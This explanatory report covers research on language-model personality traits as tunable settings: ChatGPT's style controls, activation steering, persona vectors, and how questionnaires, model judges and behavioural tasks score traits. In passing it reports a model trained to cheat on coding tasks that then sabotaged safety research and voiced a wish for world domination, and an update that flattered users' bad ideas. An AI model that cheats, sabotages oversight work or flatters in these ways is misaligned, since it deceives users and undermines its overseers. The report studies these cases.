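# Optimism, skepticism and other character traits as adjustable settings in language models

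## What it means to treat a character trait as an adjustable setting

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differ in how they tend to respond. One model may reassure a user where another hedges, and an update can change a model's tendencies. A tendency counts as a trait when it shows across many different prompts, as optimism, skepticism and warmth can. Researchers and companies increasingly treat traits as quantities that a developer, or even a user, can measure and turn up or down.

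OpenAI's ChatGPT is a familiar example. In November 2025, OpenAI updated its menu of ready-made styles, with names like Friendly, Candid and Quirky, and said it was experimenting with finer controls, which it released on December 19. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users could now adjust how warm and how enthusiastic the chatbot was, and how much it used emojis, headers and lists. Each control can be set to More, Default or Less.

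OpenAI's help page for these controls, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, illustrates them with a single request for tips on preparing for a job interview. With warmth turned up, the sample reply opens "You've got this" and suggests practicing a few strong stories. With warmth turned down, it recommends company research and practiced answers in the style of an office memo. The two replies give much the same advice. OpenAI describes the controls as a way to adjust the "vibe" while keeping the same capabilities.

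Warmth is harder to measure than emoji use, and setting it to "More" only means more than the default, which can change. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of its model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the same model's tone more measured. A user who kept warmth on "More" through both updates may well have received a different amount of it after each one, and the menu has no number that would show the change.

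### What goes on inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about three-quarters of an English word per token. The model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Your bakery will probably", the candidates might include "survive" and "struggle". At this level, a trait such as optimism is a tendency to favor tokens like "survive" across many such selections.

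The computation in between happens in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. GPT-3, an early large model, has 96 layers. The lists range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

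A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they change with every token. The weights are stored numbers that determine what each layer does, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever enters the stream, including anything a researcher adds, stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

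Training sets a model's weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that good prediction requires modeling the people in those documents. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and a plausible continuation depends on some grasp of his motives. The paper uses the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate.

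In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues see this as refining one of the many personas the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how fully this explains model behavior. The default persona is the character that results from post-training and appears when no prompt or intervention changes it.

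Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models. They had the models play 275 roles, recorded the average activations for each, and found that the roles varied most along a range from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default persona was just 0.03 from the sober end. The defaults still differed between models. The traits nearest to them included "calm" and "methodical" for Google's Gemma, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Meta's Llama. Adjusting a trait therefore moves a model away from a character it already has.

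If post-training works on whole characters, training that targets one behavior may change others too. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, reports that when the company trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic thinks the training made a malicious character more likely, since such a character would cheat.

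### From types to scales

The idea of a trait as a scale comes from human psychology. The Big Five model describes a personality by its position on five dimensions: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood). A person can fall anywhere between introvert and extravert.

Work on language models has borrowed the idea of a scale and applied it to schemes besides the Big Five. *Fusian* (2026) takes its traits from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular questionnaire that sorts people into types. The paper criticizes earlier methods for treating traits as categories, such as "Extroverted" or "Introverted", and aims for a stated intensity instead. Sample replies in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) illustrate the two ends of a Big Five dimension. The model writes as someone who finds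 spreadsheets therapeutic when conscientiousness is turned up, and as someone who scrolls through social media until two in the morning when it is turned down.

The model only produces text that a conscientious or careless person might write, and the same paper warns against treating such output as the equivalent of human personality. The Big Five also don't include optimism or skepticism, so anyone who wants to adjust those traits must first define them.

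### Six conditions for a tunable trait

A dimension is a trait treated as a scale, and a tunable parameter is a dimension that someone can set at will. A trait must meet six conditions to count as a tunable parameter.

1. Somebody can measure it. The usual instrument is a judge, a second language model that scores replies against a written rubric, often from 0 to 100. Without a score, nobody can tell whether a setting did anything, and a score is only as good as the rubric's idea of the trait.

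2. Expression rises steadily with the setting. A control that gives more optimism up to the halfway mark and less beyond it is a poor control. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested this for the Big Five with questionnaires they had kept out of training, and obtained monotonicity correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

3. A requested level can be hit. This asks for more than a steady rise, because the number on an internal control has no behavioral meaning of its own. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, point out that the same strength can produce different amounts of a trait in different models. They measured the relation first and then made requests. Asked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, one model delivered 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions. Some levels may lie out of reach altogether: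 in another model, only 14 of 28 requests across seven traits fell within the range the control could produce.

4. The trait moves without dragging others along. More warmth should not mean more flattery. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, left the model praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its tests before release had missed the problem, as Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, recounts.

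5. The setting holds across contexts. It should mean the same in the fortieth message as in the first, and for a medical question as for a recipe. Lu and colleagues found that models slip away from their default persona in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or with users who press them to reflect on their own workings. Some variation is deliberate, though. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that a Friendly chatbot will still write plain code, and that a saved preference for serious replies can override the style.

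6. Ability and safety stay intact. A more cheerful model should still get its sums right and refuse what it refused before. OpenAI states that a change of personality alters neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows, but the help page offers no measurements to back this up.

A trait can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A smooth, accurate control over optimism is of little use if it also causes the model to make more factual errors, and a test of smoothness alone would not detect that problem. The following sections assess the evidence against all six conditions.

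### Tone, belief and choice

Measurement, the first item on the list, becomes difficult once we ask what an optimistic answer is optimistic about. For example, a baker might show a chatbot eight months of accounts, mention that the lease is up for renewal, and ask, "Will my bakery survive?"

The reply may be optimistic in tone. A tone can be kind or tactless, but it isn't a claim that can be true or false. The reply can open by admiring what the baker has built or by describing the months in which costs exceeded sales, and give the same estimate either way, say a 50 percent chance that the bakery lasts another three years.

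The estimate is a belief, or at least a statement of one, and it can be optimistic whatever the tone. Suppose the model reads the same accounts and gives a 60 percent chance of survival, in neutral prose. Unlike a friendly opening, this figure can be inaccurate. If the model gives many bakeries a 60 percent chance, about 60 in 100 should survive, and if only 50 do, its estimates are too optimistic.

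Optimism can also affect the recommendation. Suppose renewing the lease gains the baker $60,000 if the business survives and loses $80,000 if it fails. If *p* is the chance of survival, the expected gain is 60,000*p* − 80,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds about 0.57. The baker should expect to lose $10,000 if the chance of survival is 50 percent and to gain $4,000 if it is 60 percent, so ten points of extra optimism in the estimate are enough to reverse the advice. The advice can become more optimistic even if the estimate doesn't change. A model that puts survival at 50 percent and still recommends renewal has given less weight to the loss or more weight to the baker's hopes.

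A judge that gives the whole reply a single mark for optimism may fail to separate its tone, its probability estimate and its recommendation. A cheerful opening could raise the mark even if the estimate hasn't changed, and the judge could miss a reckless recommendation written in flat prose. The distinction matters just as much to the person adjusting the trait. Someone who wants encouragement wants a more cheerful tone with the same estimate, while someone correcting a model that habitually underrates small businesses wants higher estimates in the same tone.

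ChatGPT's personality menu is meant to change tone, but in OpenAI's own sample replies the substance also shifts a little with the style. When a user asks whether you could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Efficient reply begins "Possible but limited", while the Candid reply begins "not really" and soon qualifies that. When a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it, the Professional reply says they probably are, while the Efficient reply says "without more data you cannot conclude anything." OpenAI chose these replies as illustrations, so they don't measure how much the styles differ in practice.

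### Three places to make the change

Someone who wants a more optimistic answer for the baker can change the prompt, the activations or the weights. The prompt is the easiest to change. A user can ask for encouragement, and a company can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. OpenAI's release notes label the January 2026 change to the default personality a system prompt update.

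A researcher can adjust a trait while the model is writing, without changing its weights, by adding a trait vector to its activations. A trait vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the trait. The other method is to change the weights, which takes further training, either of the model itself or of an adapter, a small removable set of weight changes.

Lambert ranks prompting lowest in both effect and effort, followed by steering the activations and then training. He thinks prompting works surprisingly well but is not stable. He and his coauthors tested this in *Open Character Training* (2025) by telling models to break out of character and checking whether the persona was still recognizable. Personas set by a system prompt were easily broken, and steering gave inconsistent results across models. Characters trained into the weights held up best.

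## How a trait is scored

Whether researchers adjust a trait through the prompt, the activations or the weights, they need a number to tell how much it changed. They get one by giving the model a personality questionnaire, having a judge rate its free text, or setting it a task and recording what it chooses. These methods can give conflicting results for the same model, and when they do, the questionnaire result usually differs from the other two.

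### Questionnaires

Most questionnaires for models come from human psychology. The researcher presents a statement such as "I worry about things", and the model replies with a number from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. For example, agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism. The researcher subtracts those answers from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the answers to get the trait score.

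The flipping matters because some respondents agree with almost anything. Psychologists call this acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for its size in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measured it as the difference between the average score on ordinary items and the average on reverse-keyed items after flipping. The difference is near zero for a consistent respondent, and it also averaged near zero among about a million people. On a scale four points wide, it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

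Those models are old now, but the problem has outlived them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They treat each answer as the result of a trait, which pushes ordinary and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions, and a response bias, which pushes both the same way. If *F* is a model's average on the ordinary items and *R* its average on the reverse-keyed ones before flipping, then on a scale with midpoint 3:

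trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

A model with *F* = 4.2 and *R* = 3.4 has a trait score of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8. A questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items would have given a trait score of 4.2.

People who score high on forward-keyed items (*F*) tend to score low on reverse-keyed ones (*R*). On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations between the two scores lie between −0.69 and −0.82 for the Big Five. Among models they lie between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that gives high numbers to forward-keyed items tends to give them to reverse-keyed items too. By this measure, response bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, explains only part of this bias, because some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones. The proprietary models were less biased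 than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

The same bias can make a bad questionnaire look good. Psychologists check whether answers to a scale's items correlate, as they should if the items measure the same trait. Meyer and colleagues found that in models, this consistency depended almost entirely on how many items were reverse-keyed. It looked excellent on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items but fell to about zero on balanced scales.

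Meyer and colleagues compared different models in their default state. Comparing one model's scores before and after steering is easier because a constant bias cancels out, but steering may change the bias. An intervention meant to make a model more agreeable could also make it agree with more statements, and a scale without reverse-keyed items would count both effects as agreeableness. Probability questions also need reverse-keyed versions. If a model gives a bakery a 60 percent chance of surviving and, when asked separately, a 60 percent chance of failing, its answers show a bias toward high numbers rather than optimism.

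A score should also be similar when the test is repeated, which psychologists call test-retest reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for people taking a standard Big Five questionnaire. Single answers from models are less consistent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models that received an identical item twice gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models a set of questionnaires twice and found that stability varied with the model and the questionnaire. Answers can still change when a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its token choices, is set to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research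 in psychology* (2025) lists hardware rounding differences and unannounced model updates as other causes.

A score's reliability limits how well it can predict behavior. If the reliability is 0.40, the score's correlation with even a perfectly measured behavior cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Averaging makes scores much more reliable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the models' average scores across 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915. It is harder to establish what the stable average measures.

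In a person, liking parties is evidence of extraversion. A model has never been to one, so its agreement with "I like to go to parties" may be evidence of something else. Psychologists require measurement invariance before they compare two groups on a test, meaning that the items must relate to the trait in the same way in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) expresses the idea with a simple equation:

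answer to item *i* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × trait + noise

Here α*ᵢ* is the item's baseline and λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If λ for the party item is large in people and close to zero in models, a 4 from a person and a 4 from a model mean different things. In people, the items of a Big Five questionnaire fall into five clean groups, one per trait. Sühr and colleagues had three models fill in the questionnaire a hundred times in each of several setups, mostly under different personas, and found this pattern in none of the models.

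*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied demanding reliability and validity checks to models' questionnaire answers, and the largest chat models did well. This may be because capable models identify which items measure the same trait and answer them consistently. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested this explanation by replacing the models' ratings with the probabilities they assigned to written responses, and the items no longer grouped by trait.

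Writing questions about language models' own habits does not by itself make their self-reports match their behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items on habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each one to every model 30 times. The answers were very stable and fell into five groups. Contreras then had 151 people rate a sample of the models' actual replies for the same five qualities. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. Only verbosity did noticeably better, at 0.40, and even that figure is uncertain with 25 models. Raters agreed most about how guarded the models were, yet self-reports of guardedness correlated with their ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average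 model, but the raters placed it slightly above average.

### Free text and the judge

The judge sees the rubric, the question and the model's reply. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user suggested that modern architecture lacks the charm of older styles, and the judge scored replies for sycophancy on the usual scale from 0 to 100. A reply that called the question "a nuanced one" scored 0.0, one that praised it as insightful scored 26.6, and one that began "Oh, absolutely!" scored 84.0.

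The decimals come from the way researchers read the judge's next-token probabilities. They could simply take the number the judge is most likely to write, but many of them average over all the numbers it might write, weighting each by its probability:

score = Σ *z* · *p*(*z*) / Σ *p*(*z*)

Here *z* runs over the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of the token for *z*. For example, the judge might give a probability of 0.5 to "70", 0.3 to "80", 0.1 to "60", and the remaining 0.1 to tokens that aren't numbers. The numerator is then 35 + 24 + 6 = 65, the denominator is 0.9, and the score is 65 / 0.9 ≈ 72.2. Jin and colleagues use the 20 most likely tokens and record no score if the numbers among them have a combined probability below 0.25.

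Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, uses information that the likeliest score alone leaves out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average was more accurate than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 cases. But a judge that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 100 produces the same average as one that is certain of 50. Researchers then average again over many replies and questions, so a mean of 50 could describe a model that is mildly sycophantic throughout or one that is extremely sycophantic half the time.

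Steering studies usually add a second score, for coherence, because a strong intervention can turn a model's output into gibberish. Coherence means only that the text is intelligible, so a fluent but made-up answer can score highly. The scores can also be puzzling. The reply that called the architecture question nuanced got 68.8 for coherence and the emphatic one got 99.1, although both openings are intelligible.

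Agreement between judges and people ranges from almost perfect to moderate, and much of the spread seems to come from the difficulty of the test. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70, a difference that would be hard to miss. *PERSONA* (2026) used 200 responses chosen to cover the whole range of expression, and its judge correlated with three human experts at 0.91 on average. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared a judge with one annotator on 50 steered outputs and found an agreement of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Contreras studied unsteered models, whose replies presumably differ less, and the judges' ratings of the models correlated with people's at 0.51 on average and at only 0.25 for deference.

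A judge that can tell a flatterer from a critic may still be unable to tell a reply that should score 55 from one that should score 65, and a finely graded slider requires that distinction. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) cautiously used its judge's 0-to-100 scores only to sort replies into three bins. In a check on 100 replies, people judged 79 to be clearly at one end of the trait, and the judge's filter caught 82 percent of those.

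Several judges are better than one, but they can share a bias, and then their agreement proves little. Jin and colleagues added three more judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to compare their method with an older kind of steering. All three rated the new method's text more coherent, by 11.7 to 16.1 points, and none found a clear difference in how accurately the two methods hit a requested level. Contreras found evidence of a shared bias in ratings of verbosity, which correlated with word count at 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for human raters. On responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, models' self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 and with people's at 0.18. Checking the questionnaire only against the judges would therefore have made it look successful, though Contreras treats the contrast between judges and people as suggestive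 because it rests on 25 models and one borderline test.

Some researchers combine the two methods. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), the steered model responds to questionnaire statements in free text, and a judge converts each response into a score from 1 to 5. This should reduce the bias toward one end of the scale, because the steered model doesn't choose the score. However, the score still depends on the model's description of itself, which can be wrong.

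### Behavior in tasks

Researchers can score a trait by giving the model a task and recording what it does. In the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards add points and bad cards subtract them. The number of cards turned over is a measure of risk-taking. To measure sycophancy, researchers can have a model answer moral dilemmas, present them again with a user's contrary opinion, and count how often the answer changes.

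Tasks can have artifacts too, even though such counts seem more objective than a judge's impression. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favors the letter B will appear to seek risk. Meyer and colleagues found that models' consistency collapsed in choice tasks too when the risky option changed places. Researchers also need a reason to treat a task as a measure of the trait. That reason usually comes from research on people, which again raises the question of measurement invariance.

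Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior on tasks. They gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one questionnaire on the Big Five and one on self-regulation. The tasks covered risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Each model took every test 27 times, three for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

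They then used prompts to give the models an agreeable persona and tested which scores could be used to detect it. Self-reported agreeableness had a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by e^3.95, or about 50. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 depending on how the persona was written, so the effect was always small. Similarly, a persona with strong self-regulation could be detected from the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

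The test may have been too hard, since an agreeable character needn't change its mind about a moral dilemma whenever a user disagrees. In people, too, a broad trait rarely correlates with a particular behavior above 0.20. A year later, largely the same team took up this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They kept the Big Five but added questions about the behavior itself, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a given card game. In people, answers to similar questions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

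When the questionnaire and task came in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, while the Big Five stayed near zero on the same tasks. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a fresh conversation, the correlation for honesty, defined here as stating confidence accurately and consistently, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly similar between conversations, but their behavior changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the task, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to follow it while the text is still in view. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation across conversations.

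For implicit bias, measured by how a model pairs names from social groups with good and bad words, the link between self-report and behavior was stable but reversed. Models gave more stereotyped answers in conditions where they professed a stronger intention to avoid bias, so a self-report can predict behavior and still be false. Personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link to behavior in any model that had lost it.

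For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios that test narrow parts of the Big Five, such as sociability or anxiety. They tried the scenarios on up to 94 people and kept the 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports. The correlations were modest, from 0.21 to 0.54, and might be weaker in new participants because the team revised scenarios until they passed. In each scenario, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how much it would pay, and then explains its choice in about 50 words. A judge scores the number and explanation together from 1 to 5, and the team adjusts this score to the distribution of human scores. On a sample of 200 responses, the judge came within one level of the human raters 98.5 percent of the time.

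The gap is the squared difference between the self-reported and decision-based scores, averaged over the five traits. People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Eleven of the 14 models had larger gaps, up to 2.17. The smallest gap, 0.189, came from a tiny Qwen model that stayed near the middle of the scale in both tests, so a small gap can simply mean that a model has no pronounced traits.

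Yang and colleagues also gave the models personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on each trait. For 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed by 0.31 points in its self-reports and by 0.54 in its decisions. The personas still affected every model's decisions, which missed the target by between 0.32 and 0.92 points on average. A model that ignored its persona would make the same decisions under both targets and miss by an average of at least 1 point.

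Two of these studies found that personas barely change behavior, and one found that they partly change it. Yang and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the trait mattered to people's choices, which explains some of the difference. Their score also depends partly on the written explanation, where a persona can show in the wording alone. Models may also need prompting to act on a persona. When Yang and colleagues had them state their persona, say which trait the situation involved and plan a consistent action, the average gap shrank by 21 percent.

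These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model's self-reports predict its behavior best when they are about that specific behavior, when they are still in the conversation as the model acts, or when the behavior is stable. The first study met none of these conditions when it compared answers about agreeableness with a test of sycophancy. In all three studies, a persona changed what a model wrote about itself more readily than what it chose. But the studies set personas through prompts, and steering the activations or retraining the weights could produce a larger or smaller gap.

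### Matching the score to the claim

A questionnaire with balanced items can show that an intervention changed how a model describes itself, but it is weak evidence that the model behaves differently and a poor basis for ranking different models. A judge's score can show that ordinary replies now fit the rubric better, and it is more reliable for large shifts than for small ones. A task can show that a particular kind of decision changed, but a result on one task is weak evidence about other tasks, as the contrast between honesty and sycophancy shows.

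The claim that a model has an adjustable dimension of optimism covers its self-description, tone, forecasts and advice, so it needs several kinds of scores that change together. If a steered model calls itself an optimist and writes more cheerfully, but gives a baker the same odds and the same advice about a lease as before, the setting controls its tone.

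## Finding which dimensions a model has

Researchers can score a model for optimism even if optimism isn't one of the dimensions along which the model varies. The word may cover several tendencies that vary separately, or only part of a larger one. To find the dimensions, researchers can start from human trait names, such as the Big Five, and look for each trait in the model. Alternatively, they can collect varied behavior, use a statistical method to find which behaviors change together, and then name the resulting groups.

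Human trait names are easy to interpret, but a list of them may leave out habits that matter mainly in chatbots, such as adding disclaimers. Dimensions found in the data depend less on human psychology, though somebody still has to choose the data and interpret the results.

### Components and factors

The usual statistical methods are principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model plays four characters, and a judge scores each one for cheerful tone and for hopeful forecasts. The table shows how far each score is above or below the four characters' average.

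| Character | Cheerful tone | Hopeful forecasts | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clown | +4 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| Campaigner | +2 | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| Undertaker | −4 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Doomsayer | −2 | −4 | −6 | +2 |

Tone and forecasts mostly rise and fall together, so the sum of the two scores captures most of what distinguishes the characters. The squares of the sums add to 144 and the squares of the differences to 16, so the sum accounts for 144/160, or 90 percent, of the variation. PCA finds such combinations automatically. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.

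A component can be useful even if it accounts for little of the variation. Suppose a model's cheerful tone and favorable forecasts usually increase together. A researcher might label their sum "optimism" and drop the difference between them, but making the tone more cheerful without changing the forecasts requires both components.

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between scores and assumes that a few hidden factors produce them. Unlike PCA, it also allows each score to vary for reasons of its own. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the standard form of the model:

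**R** = **ΛΛ**ᵀ + **Ψ**

**R** is the table of correlations between the scores, **Λ** contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor, and **Ψ** contains the variance that each score shares with no other. Suppose three scores depend on a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The predicted correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The last score's unshared variance is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so about half of its variation is unrelated to the factor. In practice, the researcher knows the correlations and estimates the loadings from them.

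Even random numbers yield some factors, so the researcher has to decide how many to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, compares the real data with random data of the same size. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor does in 95 percent of 500 random datasets.

The researcher must also choose a rotation. Many different sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, and rotating the factors means choosing a set that is easy to interpret. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin rotation lets them correlate. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020), a guide to these methods, recommends allowing correlations first and switching to uncorrelated factors only if the correlations are small. If a study used varimax, its factors may therefore be uncorrelated because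 of the rotation rather than because of the model.

### Roles and traits in activation space

Lu and colleagues ran a PCA on role vectors, and its first component is the range of roles on which they located the default persona. To make the vectors, they combined five system prompts for each of 275 roles with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used a judge to discard replies that didn't play the part, then averaged the activations over the rest. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

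A few components account for most of the variance in these vectors. Reaching 70 percent took 4 components for Gemma 2 27B, 8 for Qwen 3 32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. In ordinary chat replies, however, the components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the reply's topic and sentence structure.

The first component is very similar across the models, and the later ones are less so. Activations in different models don't share coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role aligned with the component in each model. For the first component, the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. The second component correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama. In both, it runs from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and procrastinators. Gemma's second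 component runs roughly from informal to systematic roles and correlated below 0.61 with the other two. The third component correlated at 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

Even the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, it didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend finding the Assistant direction by subtracting the average role vector from the default persona's average activation, because this method doesn't depend on which component PCA ranks first.

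These dimensions may come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues ran the same replies through the version of Gemma from before post-training, and its first three components closely matched those of the finished model, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 out of 1. Because the finished model wrote the replies, the comparison shows only that both versions represent the characters similarly when processing existing text. The earlier version might not produce those characters as readily itself.

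Lu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 240 traits. For each trait, they wrote prompts that encouraged it and prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted the average activations under the second set from those under the first. It took 4 components to account for 70 percent of the variance among the resulting trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama. The components also matched more closely across models than they had for roles. Among the top three, every correlation between matching components was at least 0.70.

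The first component of trait space runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, impulsive and bitter. It resembles a measure of how well a character would suit the role of assistant, and it combines traits that the Big Five separates: conscientiousness, emotional stability and, in Llama especially, agreeableness. The second runs from analytical to intuitive in Qwen and Llama, and from understated to expansive in Gemma. The third runs roughly from approachable to erudite. Lu and colleagues chose these labels by looking at the traits at each end, and another reader might choose different ones.

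### Factors in behavior

Role and trait vectors come from characters that researchers tell the model to play. *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) looked for dimensions in the variation that arises during conversation. A simulated user held 2,500 15-turn conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. In each one, it played one of 25 kinds of user, assigned at random, in one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. A factor analysis with oblimin rotation produced four factors, which Baines and colleagues named Tone, Initiative, Didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and Epistemic Caution (care about claiming to know things).

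They measured the factors' reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items belonging to a factor receive consistent answers. If a factor has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, then in its standardized form

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3, for example, have an alpha of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. The four factors had alphas between 0.72 and 0.87, which would be respectable for a human questionnaire. However, a tendency to pick the first option could inflate these values unless the order of the options is balanced.

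The factors replicated only partly, both in other models and when Baines and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with Qwen2.5 7B. The factors also may not be independent controls. The researchers trained one adapter to raise Initiative and another to lower it, and both reduced Epistemic Caution.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used judges' scores instead of self-reports, and compared altered versions of a model instead of conversations. They pushed Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base version and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B toward one trait at a time, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, training on sample replies, or reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. This gave them 73 to 89 successful versions of each model, which they treated as individuals in a population. They scored every version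 on 19 traits and ran a factor analysis with varimax rotation.

Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

- The first groups narcissism (with a loading of 0.86), claims of superintelligence (0.85), a taste for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81) and sycophancy (0.73).
- The next sets agreeableness (0.88) and care for the user (0.83) against punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44) and neuroticism (−0.43).
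- The last groups honesty and humility (0.92) with cooperation (0.78) and rule-based ethics (0.75).

To check whether two models share a factor, Hunter and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the loadings of trait *i* in the two sets, then

φ = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² · Σ *bᵢ*²)

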